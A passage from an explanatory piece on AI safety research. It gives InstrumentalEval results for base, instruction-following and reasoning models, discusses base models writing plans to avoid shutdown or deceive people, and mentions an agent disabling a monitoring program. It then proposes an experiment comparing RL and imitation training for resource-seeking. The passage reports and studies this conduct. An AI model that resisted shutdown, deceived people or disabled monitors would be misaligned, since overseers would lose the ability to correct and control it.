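| 4B, base | 65.9% | 23.5% |
| 4B, instruction-following | 71.8% | 4.2% |
| 4B, reasoning | 81.7% | 9.9% |
| 30B, base | 60.0% | 25.4% |
| 30B, instruction-following | 81.7% | 2.8% |
| 30B, reasoning | 73.2% | 4.2% |

The base models often produced plans to avoid shutdown or deceive people, though they had no instruction training. Imitating text is therefore enough for a model to write such plans when a prompt encourages them. Later training mainly made the models better at following the prompt, whether it encouraged or discouraged these plans. With the discouraging prompt, the reasoning models produced them slightly more often than the instruction-following models, but the difference came from only a few answers, and Hoscilowicz warns against concluding much from gaps that small.

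InstrumentalEval also records what a model writes about an imagined situation, which may differ from what an agent does with real tools. A model can write a convincing plan to escape shutdown because the question resembles a story, even if it isn't pursuing any goal. An agent could also disable a monitoring program because the program was slowing down its task, and write nothing suspicious.

A cleaner experiment would train three copies of the same SFT model on the same tasks: one by RL, one by imitating its own successful attempts, and one by imitating a teacher. Training would continue until all three succeeded equally often. The researchers would then move the goal, as in the example of the mouse and the cheese, and see which copies followed it. They could also give each copy opportunities to gain resources or avoid interruption when the task required neither. If the RL copy took these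 opportunities more often than the others, and did so more when its training rewards had come later, that would be good evidence for the feedback-gap argument.
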